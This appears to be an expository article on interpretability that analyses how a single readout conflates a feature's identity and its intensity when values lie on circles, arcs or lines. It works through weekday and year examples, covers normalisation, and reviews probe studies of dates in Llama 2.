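# Feature identity and feature intensity when a value is encoded as a position on a manifold

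## What a feature's strength means, and why a value on a curve complicates it

Interpretability research studies what neural networks represent internally and how they produce their outputs. Its basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that a model represents in its internal numbers, for example that a text is in Arabic, that a speaker is angry, or that an event took place in 1969. Researchers usually measure a feature with a single number and take a larger number to mean a stronger feature. This works reasonably well for properties that are either present or absent. It is less reliable for a property with many possible values, such as a year or a day of the week, because a model may encode the value in the direction of a vector. The number meant to measure strength then changes with the value too.

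Suppose a researcher has built a detector for Monday that gives 1 when a text is plainly about Monday and 0 when it involves no day of the week. On a new sentence it gives 0.62. Monday may be weakly present, because the sentence only hints at the start of the working week. Or Tuesday may be fully present, and the model stores it close enough to Monday for the detector to respond. If the seven days sit at equal steps around a circle, a full-strength Tuesday or Sunday produces a reading of almost exactly 0.62.

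### Vectors, readouts and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, the activation vector. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, keep a running total of these lists, which researchers call the residual stream. The total starts as a representation of the token. Each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream at any layer as the initial representation plus everything the layers so far have added. Because the stream is a sum, it makes sense to ask what its parts are.

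One can picture an activation vector as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. The arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A direction is an arrow of length one, which matters only for where it points. To measure how far an activation vector h reaches along a direction u, one multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products. This is the dot product, and it obeys a simple rule:

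u · h = (length of h) × cos(angle between u and h)

In two dimensions, let u be (1, 0). The vectors (3, 4) and (3, 0) both have a dot product of 3 with u. The first has length 5 and points 53 degrees away from u, while the second has length 3 and points in the same direction as u. As in the Monday puzzle, the dot product mixes length and angle, so you can't recover either from the product alone.

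Measuring length instead ignores direction, so vectors that point different ways can get the same value. The length of a full activation vector also reflects everything the model represents at that token. Length is informative about one feature only after a researcher has isolated that feature's part of the vector and chosen a zero point.

Dot products and lengths are both scalar readouts, meaning rules that turn an activation vector into one number. The commonest scalar readout in research is the linear probe. A researcher collects activation vectors with known labels, say the year of the event that each text mentions, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w · h + b comes as close to the labels as possible. The usual score for such a fit is R²:

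R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the labels from their mean)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and a probe that always guesses the mean has an R² of 0. R² measures error relative to the spread of the labels, so a probe can score close to 1 and still make large errors. For example, if the years in a data set have a standard deviation of 50 and the probe's typical error is 10 years, R² is 0.96. A high R² also does not show that the model uses the information.

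Principal component analysis describes how a cloud of vectors is spread out and, unlike a probe, needs no labels. The first principal component is the direction along which the vectors vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. When two or three components account for most of the total variance, a researcher can plot the cloud along them and look at its shape. Discarding the remaining variance is not always safe, however. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, suspects that variation which looks like noise around a clean low-dimensional picture may be essential to keeping the points at the right distances from one another.

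A further complication is superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more features than their vectors have dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles, but for very many more at nearly right angles. Features whose directions are only nearly at right angles interfere with each other. If two features have directions 85 degrees apart and one is fully active, the other's detector reads about 0.09 even when its own feature is absent. This interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, though much of the field's method depends on it.

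The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the main tool for pulling such overlapping features apart. It is a separate network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the reconstruction as

x ≈ b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + …

where b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction of length one, and each f(x) is the activation of one dictionary feature on the input. To compute an activation, the autoencoder takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total of the activations, which drives most of them to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions. The word "feature"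 becomes ambiguous at this point. A dictionary feature is something that the autoencoder has learned, and it may or may not match a single property that the model represents.

### One direction, one number

These tools share an idea of what strength is, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set it out explicitly. Each feature f has a fixed direction W_f. On a particular input it also has a number, x_f, and it contributes the product x_f W_f to the activation vector. Several active features simply add up:

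x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

The direction identifies the feature, so x_f alone has to represent everything about it that varies between inputs. In the paper's experiments, which use small networks and synthetic data, x_f is 0 when the feature is absent and is otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues describe that distribution as an arbitrary choice.

If Monday and Tuesday were separate features of this kind, with directions nearly at right angles, a fully present Tuesday would add only a little interference to the Monday detector, and a reading of 0.62 would come from Monday. The reading becomes ambiguous when the days are neighbouring values of one feature, because their vectors then lie close together. The 2022 paper referred readers to an appendix on features with more than one dimension, but Olah, who co-wrote the paper, later acknowledged in the Anthropic notes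 that the team had never published it. He thought the paper's definition had conflated two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, a single direction with a single number. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, so that they combine by addition and grow more intense as their vectors grow longer. A ring of weekdays could satisfy the second claim but not the first.

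Researchers have since come to use the term "feature" more loosely. Barez and colleagues count any geometric structure in activation space, including a curved surface, as a feature if its activation predicts and causally affects the "presence or expression" of a concept. They still describe the projection onto a direction as an approximate measure of a feature's strength, and they call the linear picture a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The phrase "presence or expression" covers two possible meanings of "strength", and researchers have used the word in at least four ways.

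### What the number has been taken to mean

In the simplest sense, a feature's strength indicates whether a concept is present. *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders for discovery, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. For example, one of the dictionary features that Bricken and colleagues examine responds to Arabic script. Someone using it to find Arabic text needs only a cutoff above which the script counts as present. Values of 0.62 and 0.9 are then equivalent unless the cutoff falls between them.

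Confidence is different from presence, though the two are easy to confuse. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses linear probes to estimate the probability that a model's answer is correct. The probe computes w · h + b and applies the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0.62 should mean that about 62 in every 100 answers with that score are right, but a raw readout isn't guaranteed to correspond to a probability in this way. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), where probes sort statements into true, false and neither, a second model calibrated on separate examples converts the raw scores into probabilities. A low activation of the Arabic-script feature may be weaker evidence of Arabic script than a high one, but it doesn't make the text less Arabic.

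Anger and fear come in degrees, unlike Arabic script. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for one emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the main principal components of emotionally neutral text. The resulting vector serves as a probe, and its dot product with a new activation vector is supposed to show how strongly the emotion figures at that point. As a check, they wrote a message from a user who has taken Tylenol for back pain and varied only the number of milligrams, on the assumption that a bigger dose is more alarming. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests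 that developers could track the vectors for desperation or panic during training and deployment, and treat a spike as an early warning of misbehaviour. This works only if a higher reading means more desperation, and not some neighbouring emotion at full strength.

Finally, the number may stand for the value of a quantity. When a probe for years outputs 1969 for the moon landing and 1066 for the Battle of Hastings, the larger number means a later year, not a stronger presence. The Tylenol message contains both a value, the dose, and a degree, the alarm that the dose causes. Elhage and colleagues mention a male–female direction among word vectors, where a negative reading indicates the opposite gender rather than a strength below zero. Dictionary features can also cover only part of a scale, like those in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) that respond to overlapping ranges of the number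 of characters in a line. A falling activation in such a feature may mean only that the count is moving out of the feature's range.

Degree and value sometimes coincide. If a model places animals along one direction by size, with zero at the small end, then the reading for an elephant is both its position on the scale and the degree to which "large" applies to it. Cases like this probably help explain why the habit of using one number for both has lasted. They depend on the values lying along a line that runs outward from zero, and a model doesn't have to arrange them that way.

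### Lines, arcs and circles

The word "strength" tends to blur the difference between a feature's identity and its intensity. Identity is which feature the model represents and which value of it. Intensity is how strongly the feature is present, a number from zero upward that can change while the value stays the same. "Definitely Tuesday" and "perhaps Tuesday" share an identity but may differ in intensity, while "definitely Monday" has a different identity from both.

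Features with many values come in two main kinds. An ordinal variable, such as a person's age, a count of objects or a historical year, has an order and two ends. A periodic variable, such as the day of the week, the month or hue, returns to its start. The vectors for all the values of one feature may form a continuous curve or surface, called a feature manifold. This needs to be tested in a given model, for example by checking whether the vector for midnight on Tuesday falls between the vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday.

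A value can be encoded as a position on a circle, an arc or a line. On a circle, as on a clock face, every value is equally far from the centre and only the angle changes. An arc is part of a circle, such as the rim of the clock from nine o'clock over the top to three. Its two ends do not meet, which suits an ordinal variable. On a line, as on the edge of a ruler, equal steps in the value are equal steps in one fixed direction. The variable does not determine which shape a model uses. A line or an arc seems natural for years and a circle for weekdays, but a model could also represent the seven days with seven separate directions.

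If the hour hand can also change length, its angle can carry the identity and its length the intensity, and each can vary independently. But a detector for twelve o'clock measures only how far up the hand reaches, so a short hand at twelve can give the same reading as a longer hand at one. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the Monday reading passes 0.5 has the same problem. It responds to a full-strength Tuesday or Sunday but misses a Monday of intensity 0.4. Lowering the threshold enough to catch that Monday also makes the monitor respond to weaker Tuesdays and Sundays.

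Whether a researcher can still read one number as a feature's strength may well differ between years and weekdays, since years form a scale with two ends that can run steadily in one direction, while weekdays form a cycle that returns to its start. It also depends on facts that the number does not provide, including the shape on which the model has placed the values, the point from which to measure length, and whether the model's later computations use length as a measure of strength at all.

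## Theory: what one number can recover from a line, an arc and a circle

If a model encodes a value as a direction and a strength as a length, we can use geometry to work out what a single number recovers from a line, an arc and a circle. The results apply to a real model only to the extent that it encodes values and strengths this way, so it helps to know where this idea comes from and what assumptions it depends on.

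### Two conditions for a linear representation

In notes that Anthropic published in July 2024, Olah calls a representation linear when its features combine by addition (*composition as addition*) and a feature grows more intense as its vector gets longer without changing direction (*intensity as scaling*). Intensity as scaling restricts the shape that a ring of weekdays, or any other manifold, can have. If a vector represents Tuesday at full strength, half of that vector represents Tuesday at half strength, and zero times it represents no Tuesday. These multiples lie on a ray that starts at the zero point and passes through Tuesday. Every other point on the ring has its own ray, and if all the intensities fall to zero together, the whole ring shrinks to the zero point.

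Two values cannot share a ray, so a change of value must change the vector's direction. If the vector for Wednesday were 1.5 times the vector for Tuesday, a full-strength Wednesday would be identical to an unusually strong Tuesday, and no later computation could tell them apart. In Olah's stricter version, changes of meaning move at right angles to the ray, which leaves the vector's length unchanged.

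For composition as addition, Olah asked that a manifold be at right angles, or nearly so, to other features, though he noted that this condition is sufficient and that the necessary one is more complicated. He also considered requiring that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity with little noise. This follows from the other properties for well-separated one-dimensional features but may not for a manifold, and Olah left open whether it belongs in the definition.

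On this account, each ray behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning, and a manifold is a continuous collection of these rays. A researcher interested only in Monday can still probe along Monday's direction, which is why Olah thinks earlier successes with linear probes remain evidence for linearity. But nothing distinguishes Monday's ray from the rays on either side of it.

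Olah proposed this as a definition and doubted that it would last. Some networks also don't fit it. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) studies recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep what they have read in a single vector. The networks had to memorise a sequence of tokens and then reproduce it. Those with 48 or 64 hidden units learned to encode the token at each position by magnitude rather than direction, so scaling a vector in these networks changes what it represents. Networks with 128 or more units learned a separate linear subspace for each position, as the usual account predicts.

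### Presence and value in one formula

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write the idea as a formula. For an input x with activation vector Ψ(x),

Ψ(x) = sum of ρ_f(x) v_f(x) over the features f present in x

Here ρ_f(x) is a positive number for the presence of feature f, and v_f(x) is a vector of length one. Each v_f stays inside its own subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space through the origin). If v_f never changes, the formula reduces to the older sum of fixed directions, each scaled by one number. If v_f can turn within its subspace, its direction can carry a value. The formula is a slightly relaxed version of one that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

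Modell and colleagues then link directions to values. They treat a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them. When the feature is a year, the set is the interval from 1900 to 1999 and the distance is the ordinary difference. When it is a date, the set is a circle of 365 days on which 31 December and 1 January are one day apart. Their *continuous correspondence hypothesis* is that the direction v_f depends only on the value, that different values have different directions, and that a small change in either the value or the direction goes with a small change in the other.

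The directions therefore form a shape with the same topology as the set of values. An interval becomes a curve that has two ends and never crosses itself, a circle becomes a closed loop, and seven separate values become seven separate points. Topology doesn't determine the spacing, so a curve could crowd some decades together and stretch others. To determine the spacing, the paper adds a stronger hypothesis, that the cosine of the angle between nearby directions depends only on the distance between their values and falls as that distance grows. Under this hypothesis, lengths along the curve are proportional to distances between values.

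Any non-zero vector equals its length times a unit vector, so ρ and v always exist once a researcher has isolated a feature's contribution. The substantive assumptions are that the contributions add, that each stays in its own subspace, and that v depends only on the value.

Reading ρ as strength also requires assuming that ρ does not vary with the value. A model might give late years longer vectors than early ones. The formula would still hold, but ρ would be larger for 1990 than for 1910 even when both were equally present. Modell and colleagues used vectors of length one in their tests on colours, dates and years, so their evidence concerns v and does not test ρ.

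The meaning of ρ also needs explaining for a year, since nothing can be 80 per cent 1969. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that, for a property without degrees, the size of an activation indicates how strongly the model represents the input as involving that property. The calculations below use "1969 at strength 0.8" in this sense, with strength 1 as the level at which the value is plainly present.

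### Seven days on a circle

Put Monday at an angle of 0 and the other days at steps of 360/7, or 51.4 degrees, around a circle whose centre is the zero point. A day at angle θ and strength ρ then has two coordinates, ρ cos θ and ρ sin θ. The Monday detector measures the cosine coordinate. At full strength the days have these coordinates:

| Day | Angle | Cosine coordinate (Monday detector) | Sine coordinate |
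|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The cosine coordinates explain why a faint Monday can give the same reading, 0.62, as a full-strength Tuesday or Sunday. If the circle is continuous, every angle between Monday and Tuesday also gives this reading at some strength. For example, the point halfway between them gives it at strength 0.69.

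Vision science calls this problem the principle of univariance. Oxford University Press' *Sensation & Perception* explains that infinitely many combinations of wavelength and intensity produce the same response in a single type of photoreceptor. The cell has only one output, which depends on both properties of the light. With only one type of cone, people would have no colour vision.

The remedy is a second reading. Call the cosine coordinate a and the sine coordinate b. Then

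strength = √(a² + b²)

and the value is the angle of the point (a, b). The faint Monday has coordinates (0.62, 0), with length 0.62 and angle 0. The full Tuesday has coordinates (0.62, 0.78), with length 1 and angle 51.4 degrees. The second direction does not have to be at right angles to the first. A Tuesday detector would do, since it reads 0.39 for the faint Monday and 1 for the full Tuesday. It only has to avoid pointing the same way as the Monday detector or exactly the opposite way.

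One might hope instead to redesign the Monday detector so that it ignores Tuesday. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show when this works. They distinguish the vector a_j with which a model represents feature j from the vector b_i with which a probe reads feature i. If z_j is the strength of feature j, the probe's output is

b_i · h = z₁(b_i · a₁) + z₂(b_i · a₂) + …

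The representation vectors may lie close together, as long as the probe for each feature is at right angles to the vectors of all the others. The seven days on a flat ring can't meet this condition. Only one line in the plane is at right angles to Tuesday, and a probe along it reads 0.78 for a full Monday and 0.97 for a full Sunday. If the seven vectors spanned seven dimensions, each day could have a probe that read zero for the other six.

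The length √(a² + b²) recovers the strength of any day as a single number, but it isn't linear, and no linear readout can replace it. Suppose w · h + c equaled 1 for every full-strength point on the circle. The circle contains −v whenever it contains v, so w · v + c and −w · v + c would both equal 1. Then w · v would be 0 and c would be 1, so the readout would also give 1 when no day was present. A circle around the zero point therefore fails Olah's extra condition that a linear function can retrieve intensity.

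A raised ring passes this test. If every day has the same additional component in a third direction, perpendicular to the plane, the rays form a cone and the third coordinate increases with strength for every day. That direction would represent something like "a weekday is involved".

Even with two readings, noise can make a weak feature decode as the wrong value. If noise moves a full-strength Monday by 0.1 toward Tuesday, at right angles to Monday's ray, the angle changes by 5.7 degrees. Monday is still the nearest day, because the days are 51.4 degrees apart. At strength 0.2, the same noise changes the angle by 26.6 degrees, which is past the halfway point of 25.7 degrees, so the nearest day is Tuesday.

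### Why a cleverer number does not help

No continuous rule, whether linear like the Monday detector or more elaborate, can assign a different number to each point on the circle, even when the strength never varies.

Let f be any continuous rule that assigns a number to each angle on the circle, and compare opposite points by defining

g(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + 180°)

Adding 180° to θ swaps the two terms of g, so g(θ + 180°) = −g(θ). If g(0°) is zero, f gives the same number to the points at 0° and 180°. Otherwise g is positive at one of these angles and negative at the other. Because g is continuous, it must equal zero at some angle in between, and f gives the same number to the point at that angle and the point opposite it.

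For example, if January is at 0 degrees on the circle and April is at 90, the April detector reads zero for both January and July. A nonlinear rule may give the same number to a different pair of opposite points, but some opposite pair will always share a number. The proof also applies to loops that aren't round. If continuous correspondence holds for the dates of the year, their vectors form a closed loop, however much it bends, and any continuous readout gives some point in the year the same number as the point half a year later.

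The proof does not cover readouts that jump. One such readout is the angle itself, written as a number from 0 to just under 360, which is different for every point on the circle. It jumps at Monday's angle, from nearly 360 just before to nearly 0 just after. Ordinary averages can therefore be wrong. For example, 350 and 10 average to 180, which is on the far side of the circle.

A single reading can also distinguish a finite set of points on a circle. If the Monday detector is turned 10 degrees towards Tuesday, the seven full-strength days give seven different readings, from 0.98 for Monday down to −0.96 for Friday. The readings don't follow the order of the week (Sunday falls between Tuesday and Wednesday), but a lookup table could still match each reading to its day. The table stops working once strength varies, because a Monday at strength 0.49 has the same reading as a full-strength Sunday.

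### A century on an arc

At constant strength, a single number can distinguish every value on an arc. The argument about opposite points does not apply, because an arc has two ends. For example, if the years from 1900 to 2000 are spaced evenly from 0 to 90 degrees, the sine coordinate keeps rising, from 0 in 1900 to 0.71 in 1950 and 1 in 2000.

Once strength can vary, the reading becomes ambiguous again. The year 1969 is at 62.1 degrees, where the sine is 0.88. At strength 0.8 it gives 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.71, the reading of 1950 at full strength. The cosine coordinate separates them, being 0.37 for the weaker 1969 and 0.71 for the full 1950. Dividing the sine coordinate by the cosine coordinate removes the strength, which multiplies both:

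ρ sin θ / ρ cos θ = tan θ

The ratio is 1.89 for 1969 and 1 for 1950, regardless of strength. The length of the pair then gives the strength, which is 0.8 for 1969 and 1 for 1950. As the year approaches 2000, the cosine approaches zero and the ratio grows without limit, so in practice one computes the angle directly from both coordinates.

A linear probe can do better than the sine coordinate. When it is fitted to full-strength years spread evenly over the century, its best direction is at right angles to the direction for 1950, and R² is 0.999. A nearly perfect linear fit is therefore compatible with a quarter circle as well as a straight line. The same probe's output moves towards 1950 as the year gets fainter. At half strength, it outputs 1974 for the year 2000 and 1926 for the year 1900. When no year is present, it outputs 1950.

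Modell and colleagues describe an arc with a different spacing, on which one coordinate is exactly proportional to the value and the other is chosen to give the vector length one. If the proportional coordinate runs from 0 to 1 over the century, 1950 moves to 30 degrees, where the sine is 0.5. A linear readout recovers every full-strength year exactly, but it still outputs 1955 for 1969 at strength 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.69 is about 0.55.

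Their construction may also explain why a model would bend a curve more than an arc requires. A later layer may use the square or cube of a value as well as the value itself. Linear readouts can supply all polynomials up to order p if the curve runs through a space of p + 2 dimensions. The extra bends would then be useful, even though they look like a distortion of a simple timeline.

A short arc allows a rough linear reading of strength. The dot product with the direction for 1950 is ρ when the year is 1950 and 0.71ρ when it is 1900 or 2000. A monitor that only detects whether a year is present could tolerate an error of that size. The error grows with the width of the arc, and on a half circle the dot product would be zero for the two end values at any strength.

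### Rulers through the zero point and beside it

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to a 1976 cognitive science paper, where it meant that people encode numerical samples along an imaginary number line. Whether such a line passes through the zero point matters a great deal for strength.

If a feature is encoded on a line through the origin, its vector is zu, where u is a fixed direction and z is the value. The same number z gives both the feature's value and its strength, so halving the vector halves the value, and a value of zero means the feature is absent. This works for a quantity such as alarm, where zero alarm is the same as no alarm, but not for years, because weakening the vector for 1969 would change it to an earlier year.

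Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, name two roles that a direction can have. A *presence-coding* feature lets a linear classifier determine whether a discrete property is present, while a *value-coding* feature lets a linear function recover a real number, such as a coordinate. They trained a small network to work out the compass direction from one US city to another. Linear probes recovered the map coordinates of cities left out of the fitting with an R² of 0.98. Removing the coordinate directions from the network's vectors cut its accuracy from 98 to 22 per cent, so the network does use the lengths along these directions, and it uses them as values. Halving a city's two coordinates would move it halfway to the centre of the map, but the city would be no less present.

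A circle can arise in the same way. Prieto and colleagues also found that a network that does modular addition, as on a clock face, linearly represents sines and cosines. If a later layer uses only the cosine, halving it from 1 to 0.5 changes the angle from 0 to 60 degrees. If the layer uses both coordinates and responds only to their ratio, halving both leaves the angle unchanged. The shape of the vectors alone therefore cannot determine whether length counts as value or as strength, because that depends on what later layers compute from it.

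Now move the ruler away from the zero point. The vector becomes

ρ(b + zu)

where b is a fixed vector at right angles to u. Let b have length 1 and let z run from −1 in 1900 to 1 in 2000, so that 1969 has z = 0.38. Seen from the zero point, this straight ruler covers a range of angles from −45 to 45 degrees, the same width as the arc. Different values lie on different rays, and intensity as scaling has room to work.

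Strength is easiest to read from this shape. The coordinate along b is the strength, ρ, and the coordinate along u is ρz, so dividing the second by the first gives the value, z. For example, 1969 at strength 0.8 has coordinates 0.8 and 0.304, which give z = 0.38. A probe along u alone would output 1965.

Length is a less reliable measure of strength here than it was on the circle. At full strength, the vector for 1950 has length 1 and the vector for 2000 has length 1.41. In the formula of Modell and colleagues, where v always has length 1, ρ would therefore be 41 per cent larger for 2000 than for 1950, even though their strengths are equal. A linear readout can recover strength if and only if the full-strength vectors for all the values lie in one flat sheet that misses the zero point. The offset ruler and the raised ring meet this condition, unlike the plain circle and the plain arc.

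The calculation also shows that subtracting the average vector, the usual first step of principal component analysis, can hide strength. For full-strength years spread evenly over the century, the average is b, so subtracting it leaves zu, a line through the new zero point. Length then measures how far a year is from 1950. Modell and colleagues kept the original zero point by using uncentred components for their text embeddings.

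### Why length is a poor place for a count

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* argues that there is good reason for a model not to store a long scale as length. Its example is the number of characters so far in a line of text, which can reach 150 or more. To place the line break correctly, the model has to distinguish neighbouring counts, such as 41 and 42, across the whole range.

Suppose the counts lie along a ray with a step of δ between neighbours, and δ must exceed the noise. The vector for 150 is then 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Such large differences in length are awkward for a transformer to compute with. If the model limits the longest vector to length 1, the step shrinks to about 0.007, and noise may make neighbouring counts indistinguishable. On a flat circle, 150 positions with the same step δ need a radius of only about 24δ, and all 150 vectors have the same length.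 Extra dimensions allow a longer, more tightly bent curve at the same radius.

The paper's second argument is about computation, since the model must compare the current count with the line width. On a one-dimensional scale, a dot product multiplies the two numbers, so it keeps growing with both of them instead of peaking where they match. On a circle, the dot product depends on the cosine of the difference between the angles, so it is largest when count and width agree. A linear map can rotate one circle relative to the other to move that peak to, say, five characters before the end of the line.

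These efficiency arguments are stronger when the model has to distinguish more values. They weigh heavily against using length to encode 150 finely separated positions, but much less against using it for a coarse scale with a few levels, such as mild, moderate and severe alarm. The same paper reports that the number of characters remaining, which has a smaller range, occupies a smaller subspace.

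### What normalisation does to strength

In most current transformers, each layer works on a normalised copy of the residual stream. One common method divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, and another subtracts the mean of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation. Both usually multiply each entry by a learned constant afterwards. Before that multiplication, every normalised vector has the same length, so the layer cannot use the length of the whole original vector as a signal.

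One feature's strength does survive, as a share of the whole. Let the feature's part have length ρ and let everything else have length r, at right angles to it. If normalisation brings the total length to 1, the feature's part becomes

ρ / √(ρ² + r²)

With r = 10, a feature of strength 1 has a share of 0.100 and a feature of strength 2 has a share of 0.196, so the share is almost proportional to strength when strength is small. At strengths of 10 and 20 the shares are 0.71 and 0.89, so doubling the strength no longer has much effect. If r doubles to 20, the share of a feature of strength 1 falls to 0.050. A feature alone in the vector would have a share of 1 at any strength. Later layers therefore receive a feature's strength relative to whatever else is in the vector.

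The angle within a feature's own plane is much better preserved, because dividing by a common factor shrinks both coordinates equally. A point whose angle encodes Tuesday still encodes Tuesday after the division. This is another advantage of encoding values as angles.

Normalisation makes the resolution problem worse for a count on a ray. As the count rises, the normalised vector turns from the direction of the rest of the vector towards the feature's direction. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* points out that this turn can never exceed 180 degrees, however long the ray is. If the feature is at right angles to the rest, the limit is 90 degrees. With steps of length 1 and r = 10, going from a count of 1 to 2 turns the vector by 5.6 degrees, while going from 149 to 150 turns it by 0.026 degrees, about 220 times less.

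### What the calculations require

To apply this to a real model, a researcher has to know the subspace in which the feature varies, the zero point and the amount of interference from other features. The subspace has to include every relevant direction. For example, a researcher who studies the raised ring only in its flat plane loses the linear readout of strength.

Distances within the subspace also need a common unit. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that an invertible linear map preserves lines and subspaces, and weight matrices and learned normalisation constants can act as such maps. These maps don't preserve lengths or angles, so they can turn a circle into an ellipse, on which full-strength Monday and full-strength Tuesday have different lengths. Each day still has its own ray, and twice the length on that ray still means twice the strength.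 Comparing strengths across days requires dividing each length by that day's full-strength length.

The usual test for a genuinely two-dimensional feature does not locate the zero point. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Because this definition allows any shift, the position of the zero point does not affect whether a ring passes. But a misplaced zero point distorts the recovered strength and can change the recovered value. If a researcher places it 0.3 too far towards Monday, a Monday of strength 1 seems to have strength 0.7, the opposite point on the ring seems to have strength 1.3, and a Monday of strength 0.2 appears on the far side of the circle, between Thursday and Friday.

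A linear readout can correct for a constant error of this kind. One form of linear representation defined in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) requires that an affine function, a weighted sum plus a constant, can read each feature with a small error on every input. The constant offsets a fixed shift. Length and angle have no such constant, so the researcher must subtract the right zero point first. If the zero point moves with the context, as some intervention experiments suggest, no single correction works for either kind of readout.

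Interference from other features moves a point within the feature's plane, which distorts both strength and value. Engels and colleagues measure the overlap of two subspaces by δ, the largest dot product between a unit vector in one and a unit vector in the other. With δ = 0.05 and ten other features at full strength, the error in a single reading could reach 0.5 if all the overlaps added in the same direction. If their signs were random and each had the maximum size, the error would typically be about 0.16. That is enough to make a text that mentions no weekday appear to contain a faint one, at a meaningless angle.

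The number of dimensions a model needs to keep interference low depends mainly on how many features are active at once. Garg and colleagues prove that when at most k of m possible features are active, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for linear readouts, and nearly as many are necessary. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the number of dimensions required. Nonlinear decoding needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. Strength and value are therefore easiest to recover from inputs on which few other features are active.

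## Probe studies of years, ages and other ordered quantities

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, provided the best-known support for the view that language models represent a year as a single number. They found that a linear probe can recover the date of an event from a model's activations, and that a more flexible probe does hardly any better. Later researchers also found that years run in order along a direction, but they found structure that a single direction does not capture. This makes it doubtful that a model represents a later year simply as a larger amount of something.

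### A timeline in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists of dated names: 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. Three more lists gave the coordinates of places. They ran each name through the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, recorded the residual stream at the name's last token, and fitted a linear probe to the dates at every layer. Most of the names contain no date, so the probe depends on what the model associates with the name. R² rose through the first half of the layers, then levelled off, and was higher in larger models.

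Until then, the evidence that a projection gives a feature's presence or strength had come almost entirely from features that are either on or off, or that sort inputs into categories. To see whether dates fit the same picture, Gurnee and Tegmark compared the linear probe with a small neural network of 256 hidden units, which can learn curved relationships. At 60 per cent of the model's depth, the two probes had these R² values on names left out of the fitting:

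| Model | Probe | Historical figures | Songs, films and books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Linear | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.775 | 0.746 | 0.467 |
| Llama-2-13b | Linear | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.818 | 0.808 | 0.656 |
| Llama-2-70b | Linear | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.839 | 0.884 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe's R² is never more than 0.014 above the linear probe's, and is sometimes below it. If the release dates were spread evenly from 1950 to 2020, an R² of 0.885 would mean a typical error of about seven years. Gurnee and Tegmark took the comparison between probes as strong evidence that models represent time linearly, "or at the very least" that time is linearly decodable. The weaker claim is safer, because a nonlinear probe can only do better if the linear probe misses some information about the date, and a linear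 probe would miss almost none even if the dates lay on a quarter circle.

A probe can also produce a timeline that the model doesn't have. If the model had a separate direction for each decade, such as "from the 1960s", all at right angles, the probe could weight each direction by its decade and output roughly correct dates, even though nothing in the model put the decades in order. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem for countries and latitudes. They tested for it by leaving whole blocks out of the probe's training data, such as a century of historical figures or a decade of songs, films and books. A probe that relied on separate decade directions would have learned no weight for the missing decade.

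Gurnee and Tegmark scored each prediction by the share of other names whose predictions were closer to that name's true date, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For Llama-2-70b, leaving out a decade raised this error only from 0.105 to 0.122, and leaving out a century raised it from 0.115 to 0.119. The model seems to order the decades, though they note that a hierarchy of on-or-off features with other boundaries could also explain the result.

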